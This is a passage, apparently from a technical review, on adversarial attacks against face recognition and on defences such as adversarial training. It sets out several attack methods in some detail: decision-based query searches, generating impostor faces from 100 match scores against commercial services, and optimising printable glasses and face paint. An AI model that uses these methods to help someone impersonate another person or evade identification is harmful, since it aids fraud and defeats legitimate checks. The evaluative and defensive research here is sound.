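These rates are probably too high for the stated conditions. The thresholds were meant to accept 1% of impostor pairs, but 4.3% of the unaltered photographs matched. This resembles the faulty thresholds that Parlayıcı and colleagues found, which roughly doubled the success of two impersonation methods. The ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the percentages. FaceNet was the hardest target for almost every method, which again suggests that transfer depends on how similar the networks are.

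The three noise methods make slight changes to pixel values. Adv-TGD instead uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to redraw parts of the face. For each pair of people, it trains a small add-on to the generator for 65 steps, limits the edits mostly to the face, and blends the result into the original photograph. The jawline, eye shape and skin texture become more like the target person's, while the background stays the same.

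Based on published image-quality measurements converted to grey levels, the typical change averaged over the whole picture was about 10 levels for Adv-TGD and 5.6 for TIP-IM. Adv-TGD concentrates its change in the face, so the change there is larger than its average. It produces an altered portrait that looks natural, and its success is weak evidence of how well a barely visible perturbation will transfer.

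Ahmadieh and Karimian also submitted 100 pairs per collection to Face++, a commercial matching service, and plotted the confidence scores it returned. *Flux-Guard* (2026), a paper on another generator-based method, reports average scores from Face++ and Aliyun. High averages suggest such images transfer to commercial systems, but they don't show how many would pass at a given threshold.

### Learning from scores and decisions

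An attacker can approximate a gradient from the match scores a system returns by changing the image slightly, submitting it and checking whether the score rises. Changing each value separately in a colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels would take more than 37,000 queries for a single gradient, so practical attacks search among far fewer patterns. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) sets out the usual rules for testing such attacks, which limit both the size of the change and the number of queries.

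Hiding the scores removes most of the information about whether a small change to an image helped the attacker. Suppose the threshold is 0.35 and a change raises a stranger's score from 0.05 to 0.06. An attacker who could see the scores would know the change helped, but a system that returns only decisions would return "no" both times.

In 2019 Yinpeng Dong and colleagues showed how to attack face recognition with decisions alone, in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. Their method starts with an image that already produces the wrong decision and makes it gradually less conspicuous. For impersonation, the first image is simply a photograph of the target person. The attack then repeats four steps:

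1. Draw a random change on a coarse grid of 45 by 45 cells, favouring cells where earlier changes helped.
2. Enlarge the change to the size of the image.
3. Add a small pull towards the attacker's own photograph.
4. Submit the result, and keep it if the decision is still wrong and the image is now closer to that photograph.

The attack needs the pull because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random step is almost always at right angles to the direction the attacker wants, so it leaves the image no closer. Dong and colleagues proved that, without the pull, the number of attempts needed for one successful step grows with the square of the number of pixel values.

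Their tests of the boundary attack, an older decision-based method, show that more queries allow smaller image changes. In dodging attacks on the CosFace network, the average squared change fell from 0.020 after 1,000 queries to 0.000016 after 100,000, so the typical change per pixel value shrank about 35-fold. Hiding the scores therefore slows an attacker but does not stop one who can make enough attempts. The new method needed fewer queries than the older ones and also fooled a commercial system.

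Price alone does little to deter an attacker. *From Head to Tail* (2025) puts a call to a commercial face recognition service at $0.001 or more, so 100,000 queries could cost as little as $100. Rate limits only delay an attack. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Azure Face allows 20 requests a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid ones. At those rates, 100,000 queries take about three and a half days on the free tier and just under three hours on a paid one.

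A limit on failed attempts is far more effective. A phone that demands a passcode after five failures stops any search that needs thousands of attempts. Providers can also look for the long runs of nearly identical images that these searches submit. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs a person's face from scores alone. It takes about 40,000 queries per image, and its developers say that rate limits or coarse scores can make it impractical.

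### Drawing a new face from 100 scores

*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes an attack that avoids long searches. The attack creates a new face rather than perturbing a photograph. The system matches this face to the target person even though the two differ in, for example, apparent gender.

The attacker needs their own face network and an inverse model, which draws a face from an embedding. They prepare 100 synthetic faces that share the desired attribute, such as being male, and have embeddings that point in nearly perpendicular directions. They then ask the target system to compare each face with a photograph of the target person. The 100 scores work like coordinates, giving the proportions in which the attacker combines the embeddings. The inverse model then draws a face from the combined embedding.

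A hundred coordinates are far fewer than the 512 numbers in a typical embedding, but a match doesn't require a perfect copy. If d is the length of the embedding and k is the number of perpendicular directions, the average score between an embedding and its best approximation is about

√(k / d)

which is √(100 / 512), or 0.44, in this case. Many face networks have thresholds well below that. To reach a threshold τ, the attacker needs about d × τ² directions, or 63 for a threshold of 0.35 and 266 for one of 0.72. A higher threshold therefore makes the attack more expensive, at the usual cost in false rejections.

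The attack is "non-adaptive" because the attacker chooses all 100 images before seeing any score, so the provider has no trail of gradually changing images to detect. The figure of 100 excludes the preparation, in which the attacker compares the synthetic faces with one another, using up to 10,000 scores. The attacker does this once per service and can reuse the results for every later target.

The researchers tested the attack on Amazon's face comparison service. They counted an attempt as a success only if the new face matched the target person and had the chosen attribute. The table shows results for male faces generated to match people who did not appear male.

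| Test photographs | Amazon's threshold | Transfer without queries, % | With 100 scores, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 80 (default) | 47.96 | 91.45 |
| FairFace | 80 (default) | 0.01 | 93.87 |
| LFW | 99 | 7.06 | 5.95 |
| FairFace | 99 | 0 | 13.70 |

The scores helped most on FairFace, where the attacker's network is a poor predictor of Amazon's. On Tencent's service, they sometimes lowered the success rate. When the new faces were white, transfer alone succeeded for 91.56% of LFW photographs, compared with 81.78% with scores. Software judged whether each face had the new attribute, so the percentages do not show how different the faces would look to a person. The researchers also used faces generated from their own selfies as profile pictures on three dating apps, and passed the apps' live face checks.

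At Amazon's stricter setting for police use, the attack usually failed. *Breaking High Confidence*, by Kim and colleagues (August 2026), overcame that limit. It traced the failures of an earlier 100-query attack to three sources of error: differences between the two networks, imperfect drawing, and a poor choice of the 100 faces. In their test, the average match score was 0.33 with all three errors and 0.64 when they removed the first two and minimised the third. Their improved attack passed Amazon's threshold of 99 for 92.8% of people in LFW. On open-source systems set to accept one impostor pair in a million, it succeeded for 33% to 89%. This attack reconstructs the enrolled person's face and doesn't have to change their apparent gender or race, so its success rate is not directly comparable with the 13.70%.

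Both attacks depend on detailed scores, so returning only "accept" or "reject" would block them in their present form. Adding noise to the scores would weaken the attacks but would also make matching somewhat less accurate. The paper on the 2025 attack argues that European law may require services to disclose scores as an explanation of their decisions. That seems debatable, since a service could explain a decision without giving an exact score.

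The 2025 study also included five networks hardened against small perturbations. Four had undergone adversarial training, and the fifth was certifiably robust, meaning its developers can prove that no change below a calculated size will reverse a decision. All five had thresholds set for a false acceptance rate of 0.1% on LFW. The ranges cover five choices of attribute.

| Target network | Genuine pairs accepted, % | Attack with 100 scores, % | Transfer without queries, % |
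|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, ArcFace | 38.9 | 0 | 0.5–4.0 |
| PGD training, CosFace | 28.5 | 0 | 0.2–1.2 |
| TRADES training, ArcFace | 12.8 | 0 | 0.9–12.2 |
| TRADES training, CosFace | 51.9 | 0 | 0.4–2.2 |
| Certifiably robust | 84.0 | 75.7–91.2 | 11.6–39.3 |

The zeros are limited evidence for adversarial training because these networks also rejected between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs. At looser thresholds, chosen for the best overall accuracy, the transfer version succeeded for between 4% and 83% of targets. The researchers suspect that adversarial training had changed the distribution of scores so much that the attacker's network misinterpreted them. The attack worked better on these four networks when it ignored their scores, which supports this explanation. An attacker with a similarly trained surrogate might interpret the scores correctly, but the researchers did not test this.

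The attack exploited the certifiably robust network's scores, which resembled those of ordinary networks. The network's guarantee still held because it covers only small changes to a given photograph, and the attack drew a new face instead.

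## Evading face detection and matching in front of a camera

Someone who walks past a camera can change only what they wear or put on their skin, because they cannot edit the image it records. Any pattern they use must still fool the network after it has been printed, lit and photographed.

### From a file to a face

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first altered digital photographs. They changed each pixel on the face by an average of 1.7 grey levels out of 255, and every attempt at dodging or impersonation succeeded. Printing a perturbation and scanning it back in introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, about 13 times the change the attack relied on.

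Random errors of that size would largely cancel out in the match score, but printing and photography also cause systematic errors. A printer cannot reproduce some colours and shifts others in a consistent direction. A camera blurs neighbouring points, which averages away a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, and its sensor adds noise. Compression discards more fine detail. A more distant face fills fewer pixels, so its details merge. Coloured or uneven light changes the pattern's colours, and a turned head squeezes the pattern and moves the landmarks that the software uses for alignment. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that a shift of half a pixel could ruin a perturbation, and a person walking past a camera causes much larger shifts.

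Attackers therefore look for a pattern that works on average over many simulated photographs. In the terms used for the match score, they choose the pattern p that makes this expression as large as possible:

E_{t∼T}[ L(t(x, p), y) ] − κ₁ · TV(p) − κ₂ · NPS(p)

- **x** is a photograph of the attacker, and **y** is the photograph the system will compare it with.
- **t** is one random set of conditions, such as a rotation, a distance, a brightness and some blur. **T** is the whole range the attacker expects.
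- **t(x, p)** is the simulated photograph of the attacker wearing the pattern under those conditions.
- **L** is the attacker's loss, which is s for impersonation and −s for dodging, where s is the match score.
- **E** is the average over all the conditions. In practice, the attacker averages over a random sample.
- **TV(p)**, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Subtracting it favours smooth patterns, which cameras capture better.
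- **NPS(p)**, the non-printability score, is high for colours that the printer cannot produce.
- **κ₁** and **κ₂** set how much smoothness and printability count.

The first term is known as expectation over transformation, and the other two come from Sharif and colleagues. Suppose one pattern gives an impostor scores of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.12 under three conditions, and another gives 0.42, 0.38 and 0.37. The first pattern has the highest single score, but the second has the higher average and passes a threshold of 0.35 every time. A pattern that must work in many conditions is usually weaker in each than one made for that condition alone, so the attacker needs a larger or more colourful pattern to compensate.

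### Missed by the detector or missed by the matcher

A person can escape recognition if the detector misses their face or the matcher gives it too low a score. To avoid detection, they have to make every candidate box around the face look like background. Sharif and colleagues tried this on Viola-Jones, a detector widely used at the time. It runs each region of the image through a series of tests and rejects the region at the first failure, so the attacker only needs to make each region containing the face fail one test.

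The researchers hid 19 of 20 faces from the detector by changing each pixel by an average of 16 levels, summed over its three colours, but the changes were noticeable. After adding accessories such as a blond wig, a winter hat and bright contact lenses to the pictures, they hid all 20 with an average change of 3 levels. They made these changes only in image files. Modern detectors are usually neural networks, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

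The pattern has to appear in the aligned crop of the face to defeat the matcher. Glasses and face paint appear there, but a pattern on a shirt lies almost entirely outside the crop and can hardly affect the embedding. Impersonation also requires the detector to find the face.

On video, either kind of evasion has to keep working from frame to frame. If a disguise worked in 95% of frames and frames were independent, the wearer would get through 20 frames unrecognised only about 36% of the time. The real chance would be higher because neighbouring frames resemble each other, but a success rate for single photographs still overstates the protection on video when one good frame is enough to recognise the wearer.

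Researchers can find it hard to tell whether a disguise defeated detection or matching. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, filmed 39 people walking towards a camera in various disguises, and treated a low number of recorded faces as a sign that the detector had missed faces. For 22 white participants without disguises, the number ranged from 222 to 414 with the same detector, depending on the network and distance measure used for matching. Since matching happens after detection and does not affect the detector's output, the count seems to leave out faces that the system detected but could not match to anyone.

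### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues used glasses because people can wear them without attracting suspicion. They printed a pattern on glossy paper for about $0.22 and stuck it to the front of a real pair of thick frames. The frames covered about 6.5% of the image, or some 3,300 pixels, and the attack could change those pixels to any printable colour.

The researchers calculated each pattern from about 30 photographs of the wearer instead of simulating different expressions and poses. At each step of the calculation, they also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees to allow for glasses that slip. The full 300 steps took about 4.4 hours on a laptop.

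Three of the researchers wore the glasses and stood at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows. They kept a neutral expression while moving their heads slightly. The white-box attacks targeted two classifiers, networks that choose the most likely person from a fixed list, one of 10 people and the other of 143. The table shows the percentage of photographs in which each attack succeeded. In the last column, success also required the network to assign the target person a probability above a threshold of 0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger.

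| People on the list | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 100 | 88 | 48 |
| 10 | B | 97 | 88 | 75 |
| 10 | C (larger frames) | 80 | 16 | 0 |
| 143 | A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 143 | B | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| 143 | C | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Wearer A, a 41-year-old man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of his photographs. The researchers chose the targets at random, and the wide range of results suggests that impersonation is much harder for some pairs of people than for others.

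Nobody wore the same frames with an ordinary pattern, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the calculated pattern from the effect of wearing thick frames. Wearer C was the only person with glasses in the smaller network's training photographs, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. He could not dodge it in any photograph with normal-sized frames and needed frames that covered 10% of the image. Wearer B's target on that network was C, so any glasses might have helped her. In a separate test on image files, some randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge Face++, the commercial service.

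Three wearers in one room are also a small sample. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020), a review of physical tests of adversarial hats, clothing and eyewear, found that such studies often make broad claims from a few people. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), a follow-up by the four researchers who ran the three-wearer test, reported more robust and less conspicuous frames.

### Stripes and chevrons painted on the face

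*Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026), funded by the Luxembourg Army, tested dodging on more people and with a pattern that anyone can paint. The method sets only the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons, rather than the colour of every pixel. The narrowest stripe is one-sixteenth of the image width, because people can't paint much finer ones by hand.

The researchers wanted one pattern for all faces, so they averaged over people rather than lighting conditions. Their method has five steps:

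1. Start with a random pattern.
2. Crop and align photographs from LFW, the standard test collection, and blend the pattern into selected areas of each face at 40% opacity.
3. Measure the average cosine similarity between the painted faces and reference embeddings of the same people.
4. Follow the gradient to adjust the width, angle and colours so that the similarity falls.
5. Repeat for up to 500 rounds, and keep the pattern with which the network recognised the fewest faces.

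They ran this ten times on each of four networks and tested the best patterns on ten networks. In a constrained version, the colours had to stay close to a chosen palette, for uses such as military camouflage. In simulation, small errors in copying a pattern's width, angle and colours changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on most networks and by about four points on the most sensitive.

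Flat blending does not follow the shape of a face, so the researchers next asked GPT-5.2 to paint the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. With the most effective pattern, a set of chevrons, the networks matched an average of 26.2% of genuine pairs. They still matched at least 98% of pairs when the image generator redrew the faces without a pattern, so redrawing alone did not explain the low match rate.

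In the last test, three painters used real paint to apply a random pattern, the chevrons and a set of constrained stripes to 20 volunteers, taking five to ten minutes each time. The researchers took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, with and without glasses for people who normally wore them. The table gives the percentage of genuine pairs matched by six of the networks, and the average for all ten.

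| Network | Chevrons, generated image | No paint | Random pattern | Chevrons | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 16.2 | 99.5 | 90.8 | 48.7 | 62.3 |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 3.5 | 98.6 | 90.0 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| IResNet50 | 31.0 | 99.4 | 95.7 | 80.1 | 82.9 |
| IResNet100 | 11.7 | 100 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| IResNet18 | 16.8 | 100 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| TransFace | 49.7 | 100 | 97.1 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
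| Average of ten | 26.2 | 99.5 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |

The chevrons defeated about one in five comparisons on real faces and three in four in the generated images. The random pattern alone defeated one in twenty, so the optimisation accounts for about 15 percentage points of the effect on real faces.

Simulation ranked the three painted patterns in roughly the right order but was much less accurate for the networks, although Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that it ranks both roughly correctly. IResNet100 was among the easiest networks to fool in the generated images but among the hardest with real paint, so someone who used the simulation to choose a robust network would have rejected it.

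The photographs may explain part of the gap. The researchers took all the pictures of a volunteer on the same day, in good and constant light, so genuine pairs started with high scores. The paint lowered typical scores well towards the threshold, but often not past it. With older enrolment photographs or a stricter threshold, the same paint would probably defeat more comparisons. Several volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they were painted. The researchers suggest a strict threshold may be the reason, but they did not count the failures or report whether the random pattern had the same effect.

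### Hats, stickers, makeup and light

Stickers, like glasses, confine the pattern to a small area and depend on accurate printing. A flat sticker also bends on a curved face. Textures for 3D-printed masks avoid this problem because the attacker optimises them on a model of the face's shape. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that one such method can also get past checks for fake faces, but it requires a 3D printer and a close fit.

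Adversarial makeup is usually meant for impersonation. ImU alters the lips with lipstick, but it needs photographs of both the wearer and the person being impersonated, and a separate calculation for each wearer. A projector can put a calculated pattern on the face without printing, as long as the attacker controls the lighting. *Invisible Mask* (2018) describes lighting the wearer's face with small infrared lights that a camera can record but bystanders cannot see. Its success rate of over 70% is for finding a pattern that the lights could produce, not for fooling face matching in front of a camera.

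Petrelli and colleagues tested disguises that designers had invented without any calculation. For each disguise, they reported the best result from 54 combinations of detector, network and distance measure, which favours the recognition system. The most effective disguise was a snood, a tube of thin fabric printed with lines and pulled up over the face. The best combination identified 18% of white, 33% of brown and 25% of black participants wearing it, compared with 100%, 89% and 88% without a disguise. A hat that floods the face with white light worked better on white participants (55% identified) than on brown or black ones (78% and 75%). There were only nine brown and eight black participants, so one person changes those groups' figures by 11 to 13 points.

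In earlier trials on themselves, the same researchers found that disguises worked only if they hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks over the mouth and chin failed, as did two of their three makeup designs.

Most of these changes are large. The Turku attacks moved each colour value by at most 1.3 levels, whereas a stripe with a value of 20, painted at 40% opacity over a cheek with a value of 180, gives 116, a change of 64 levels. Printed glasses are just as visible, although a bystander may take them for a fashion choice. A snood over the face hides much of the information needed for matching, so it would probably work even without an adversarial pattern.

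### Clothing on sale in 2026

Sellers often advertise "anti-surveillance" clothing as a general defence against face recognition. Adversarial Apparel, for example, promises on its *Anti-Surveillance T-Shirts* page to disrupt face recognition, body mapping and object detection together. Most of the evidence concerns person detection, in which software draws a box around a whole body, but a system that detects faces directly does not need that box.

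Biometric Update's *Researchers look for biometric systems' blind spots* describes an early example from 2020, a T-shirt that hid people from person detectors 52% to 63% of the time. Edwards (2026), in *Artist creates camouflage shirt that's specially designed to fool AI surveillance cameras*, reports that the artist Simon Weckert's "digital camouflage" shirt also targets an object detector, YOLO.

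The most useful comparison of products is Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, even though it mostly records one person walking in front of one home security camera. Garments from Yelo Pomelo and AntiAI Clothing prevented the camera's "human detected" alert, but a program that tracks body poses still found the wearer. With glasses from Reflectacles, which block or reflect infrared light, the camera still detected a person, but the reviewer's iPhone no longer recognised her face. The phone test does not show whether the detector or the matcher failed.

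Clothes by the Italian company Cap_able illustrate the difference between hiding a body and hiding a face. The company tests its designs on YOLO, an object detector. In 2023 Biometric Update reported that NtechLab, a face recognition company, had run its software on Cap_able's own video and detected every face. NtechLab has an interest in that result, but one would expect it anyway because the pattern is on the torso.

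A few designs target face detection. HyperFace, a fabric that the artist Adam Harvey developed with Hyphen-Labs, is covered with decoy eyes, noses and mouths (ITPro, *Artist creates anti-surveillance clothing*). The decoys give the detector extra faces to process but do not remove the real one, so a system that checks every face it finds could still match the wearer.

noRecognition, a project by the security specialist Bill Swearingen, had raised more than $130,000 by the end of August, according to Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*. Swearingen takes pictures of people in plain clothes, replaces the clothes with generated patterns and runs the results through ten recognition models. Sometimes the software misses the person, and sometimes it finds the person but loses the face. When Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) described this work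 in June, testing printed fabric in front of real cameras was still a goal. The project's first public test, in August, used a patterned car. TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying that it worked, but a car test is no evidence about faces.

Fast Company Middle East lists a neck gaiter among the products, along with a T-shirt and a sweatshirt. A gaiter worn over the nose could affect matching simply by covering part of the face, though the trials by Petrelli and colleagues suggest that this may not be enough while the eyes are visible.

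In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) worries that such clothing is "mostly security theater". He argues that buyers have no reason to trust it without serious testing, and that a software update could defeat even a garment that passed. None of the public tests measures how often a printed garment stops a face matcher from identifying its wearer at a stated threshold, which supports his caution.

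## Adversarial training of face recognition models

Engineers normally train a face recognition model on unaltered photographs. In adversarial training, they also alter photographs at every training step to cause errors in the model, then adjust it to give the right answer for those images too.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the network parameters that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

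min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- **θ** stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- **(x, y) ∼ D** is an image x and its correct label y, drawn from the data D. For a face network, the label is usually the person's identity.
- **δ** is a perturbation, and **S** is the set of allowed perturbations, such as all changes of up to 8 grey levels per value.
- **L** is the loss.
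- **max** picks the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most.
- **E** averages these worst cases over the images.
- **min** picks the parameters for which the average is lowest.

If the loss is low even for the worst allowed perturbation of an image, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the network. Nobody can find the worst perturbation for a large network, so engineers use the worst one that projected gradient descent finds. Low loss on that perturbation suggests that the network will resist the others but doesn't guarantee it.

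Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Their budget was 8 grey levels, and each training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their correct labels.
2. Start each image from a random perturbation within the budget.
3. Run projected gradient descent for seven steps of 2 levels each, without touching the parameters.
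4. Run the perturbed images through the network, still with their correct labels, and calculate how the loss depends on each parameter.
5. Move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The next batch faces an attack on the updated network, so the perturbations change as the network does.

Step 4 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst-case perturbation depends on the network. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum of the loss. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily during training.

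Using a weak attack in step 3 can leave the network vulnerable to stronger ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method and a large budget, the network learned to handle those perturbations but had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, saw the same failure with handwritten digits, where their network classified 99.9% of images correctly after a one-step attack but only 3.1% after a multi-step one. Network size matters too, because small networks trained against a strong attack ended up giving the same answer for every image.

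### Why random noise is a poor substitute

Engineers often add random noise to training images to prepare a network for poor cameras. This leaves out the maximum in the formula, which is the search for the pixel changes that most increase the network's error. The effects of random changes on the match score mostly cancel out, whereas those of calculated changes of the same size add up. Images with random noise therefore almost never contain the changes an attacker would choose.

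*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) compared two training methods on CIFAR-10, using attacks that could change each pixel value by up to about 8 grey levels. A network trained to give stable answers under random noise classified 94.64% of unaltered images correctly, but only 0.15% of images altered by a projected gradient descent attack. With the training method of Mądry and colleagues, the figures were 87.30% and 47.04%.

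### TRADES and the price of stability

Zhang and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts. The first is the error on clean (unaltered) images. The second is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across a nearby decision boundary.

Reducing a classifier's errors on clean inputs can make it more vulnerable to attack, as a toy example shows. Suppose an input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct answer switches between "negative" and "positive" at intervals of ε. A classifier that knows every interval makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker with a budget of ε can always change its answer by moving the input into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can make it worse.

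Their training method, TRADES, lets the engineer choose a point between these extremes:

min_θ E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_{x′} L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and x′ is the perturbed image. The first term penalises wrong answers on clean images. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the two images. The attack has to start from a tiny random change because the outputs are identical at the clean image and the gradient there is zero.

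The table shows what happened on CIFAR-10 as Zhang and colleagues increased the weight.

| Weight 1/λ | Correct on clean images, % | Correct under attack, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.9 | 41.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As the weight grows, each point of robustness gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 points under attack and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.

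### Training for people outside the training data

A face recognition network usually trains as a classifier, with one output for each person in the training photographs. Engineers then remove the output layer and compare faces by their embeddings. Most people who later enrol at a gate or on a phone were not in the training photographs, so a perturbation that leaves the training label unchanged may still move an embedding across the match threshold.

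Engineers can instead train the network so that small changes to an image barely move its embedding. If that were the only goal, the network could give every face the same embedding, which would be perfectly stable but useless for recognition. Training methods for faces therefore also have to keep the embeddings of different people apart.

Zhong and Deng did this with a penalty on triplets. For each photograph x and a photograph t of someone else, they calculate a perturbation δ that moves the embedding of x as close as possible to that of t. They then add this penalty to the usual ArcFace training loss:

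max(0, m + ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² − ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖²)

All embeddings have length 1, so each squared distance equals 2 − 2s, where s is the match score. The penalty is zero only when the perturbed photograph scores at least m/2 higher against its original than against the target. Suppose m is 1.2 and the perturbed photograph scores 0.50 against its original and 0.60 against the target. The squared distances are then 1.0 and 0.8, and the penalty is 1.4. To remove it, training has to change the model so that the photograph scores at least 0.60 higher against its original than against the target.

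Zhong and Deng fine-tuned three existing networks in this way, for no more than about three passes through the data. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same networks by adding adversarial examples to the training images. They then used all 13,233 photographs in LFW to impersonate each of five people. They set each network's threshold for a false acceptance rate of 0.1%.

They attacked the networks in two ways. The embedding attack moved the embedding of the attacker's photograph closer to the target's and succeeded if the pair crossed the match threshold. The label attack used the network's discarded last layer and tried to make it assign the attacker's photograph the same training identity as the target's. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, with budgets in grey levels, and the accuracy on clean LFW photographs and on YouTube Faces (YTF), a collection of videos.

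| Training data | Fine-tuning | Label attack, budget 10 | Embedding attack, budget 5 | Embedding attack, budget 10 | LFW accuracy | YTF accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace | None | 98.3 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 95.6 |
| CASIA-WebFace | Adversarial examples | 0.8 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 94.7 |
| CASIA-WebFace | Triplet penalty | 0.1 | 3.5 | 27.4 | 99.5 | 94.8 |
| VGGFace2 | None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 97.7 |
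| VGGFace2 | Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 5.5 | 63.8 | 99.5 | 97.2 |
| VGGFace2 | Triplet penalty | 0.1 | 6.1 | 35.6 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| MS1M | None | 69.2 | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 97.0 |
| MS1M | Adversarial examples | 0.1 | 20.1 | 62.6 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| MS1M | Triplet penalty | 0.0 | 7.9 | 61.4 | 99.8 | 96.9 |

Between 27% and 64% of embedding attacks with the same budget as the label attacks succeeded against these networks, so testing only with label attacks would have wrongly suggested that the problem was solved. Part of the gap comes from how success is defined, since a label attack has to hit one exact identity among thousands. Even so, embedding attacks are the relevant test for a system that compares embeddings.

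The triplet penalty helped least on MS1M, which contains photographs of 85,164 people, while the other two collections cover about 10,000 each. Fine-tuning the MS1M network on VGGFace2 photographs instead cut the success rate of the stronger embedding attack from 61.4% to 19.5%.

The attacks in this test were fairly weak. They took about 12 steps of one grey level for a budget of 10 and always started from the clean image, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

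### Harder pairs and fewer labels

Limits on pixel changes don't describe printed glasses or stickers, which change a small area completely. In *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations*, Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020) trained a network against such patches. An earlier defence, DOA (defence against occlusion attacks), searches for the most damaging patch position at every training step. Arvinte and colleagues chose the position at random to save time, but with ordinary pairs of photographs this made the attack too weak, and the network overfitted and did not become robust.

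The researchers made the pairs harder to tell apart by using an image generator with two separate inputs, one for identity and one for everything else, such as pose, hair and background. The generator redraws a photograph of a stranger with the enrolled person's identity but keeps the stranger's pose and background. The network then has to tell the two images apart by identity alone, while an adversarial patch covers part of the real photograph.

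They tested the network on 27 people and reported the area under the ROC curve, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. This area is the chance that a random genuine pair gets a higher similarity score than a random impostor pair.

| Version | Clean | Eyeglass pattern | Best-placed square patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.742 |
| With mirrored copies and a clearer reference photograph | 0.978 | 0.868 | 0.850 |

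The patterns covered only about 2.5% of the image. Much of the final robustness came from two steps after training that require little computation: averaging over each photograph and its mirror image, and choosing a clear photograph as the reference. Arvinte and colleagues report that their network outperformed DOA. It also trained in 11 hours instead of 25, but training the generator took another 14 hours, so the method saves time only if engineers reuse the generator.

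Karim, Khalid and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training for Face Recognition Systems using Contrastive Adversarial Learning*, tried to reduce the need for labelled photographs. They first trained a network without labels. They randomly cropped and recoloured each photograph, perturbed the result with projected gradient descent, and trained the network to keep the embeddings of the two versions close together. After 500 passes through the data, they fine-tuned the network for 50 passes on labelled triplets, which they also perturbed. The perturbation budget was 8 grey levels in both stages.

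The resulting network was about as robust as one given 250 passes of triplet training. It used a fifth as much labelled training but more than twice as many passes in total. Adding some labels to the first stage raised accuracy by roughly 30%.

Karim and colleagues found that their adversarially trained networks were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They explain that a clean genuine pair consisted of two different photographs of the same person, whereas an attacked pair could consist of a photograph and its perturbed copy. Such a pair is easier to match because the pose, lighting and age are the same. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the network would match a perturbed photograph with an older enrolment picture.

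### Training on changes of age, pose and light

*StyleAT* (September 2026) extends adversarial training to changes in a person's appearance. It fine-tunes two face networks on 52,269 genuine pairs, using the sum of three triplet losses. The first loss uses clean photographs. The second uses photographs that an image generator has altered to lower the match score, for example by making the person look older or turning the head. The third adds pixel perturbations of up to 24 grey levels to the altered photographs. In each triplet, the impostor is the most similar-looking stranger in the batch.

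The developers attacked the trained networks with full knowledge of their parameters, with the match threshold set for a false acceptance rate of 1%. The table gives the percentage of genuine pairs that one of the networks, a ResNet, still matched. The last column shows how often 181 volunteers recognised that the two photographs showed the same person. They looked at random pairs from both collections and recognised about 85% of the unaltered ones.

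| Size of the edit | LFW, before | LFW, after | VGG-Face, before | VGG-Face, after | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 88.5 | 64.8 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 84.3 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 48.2 |
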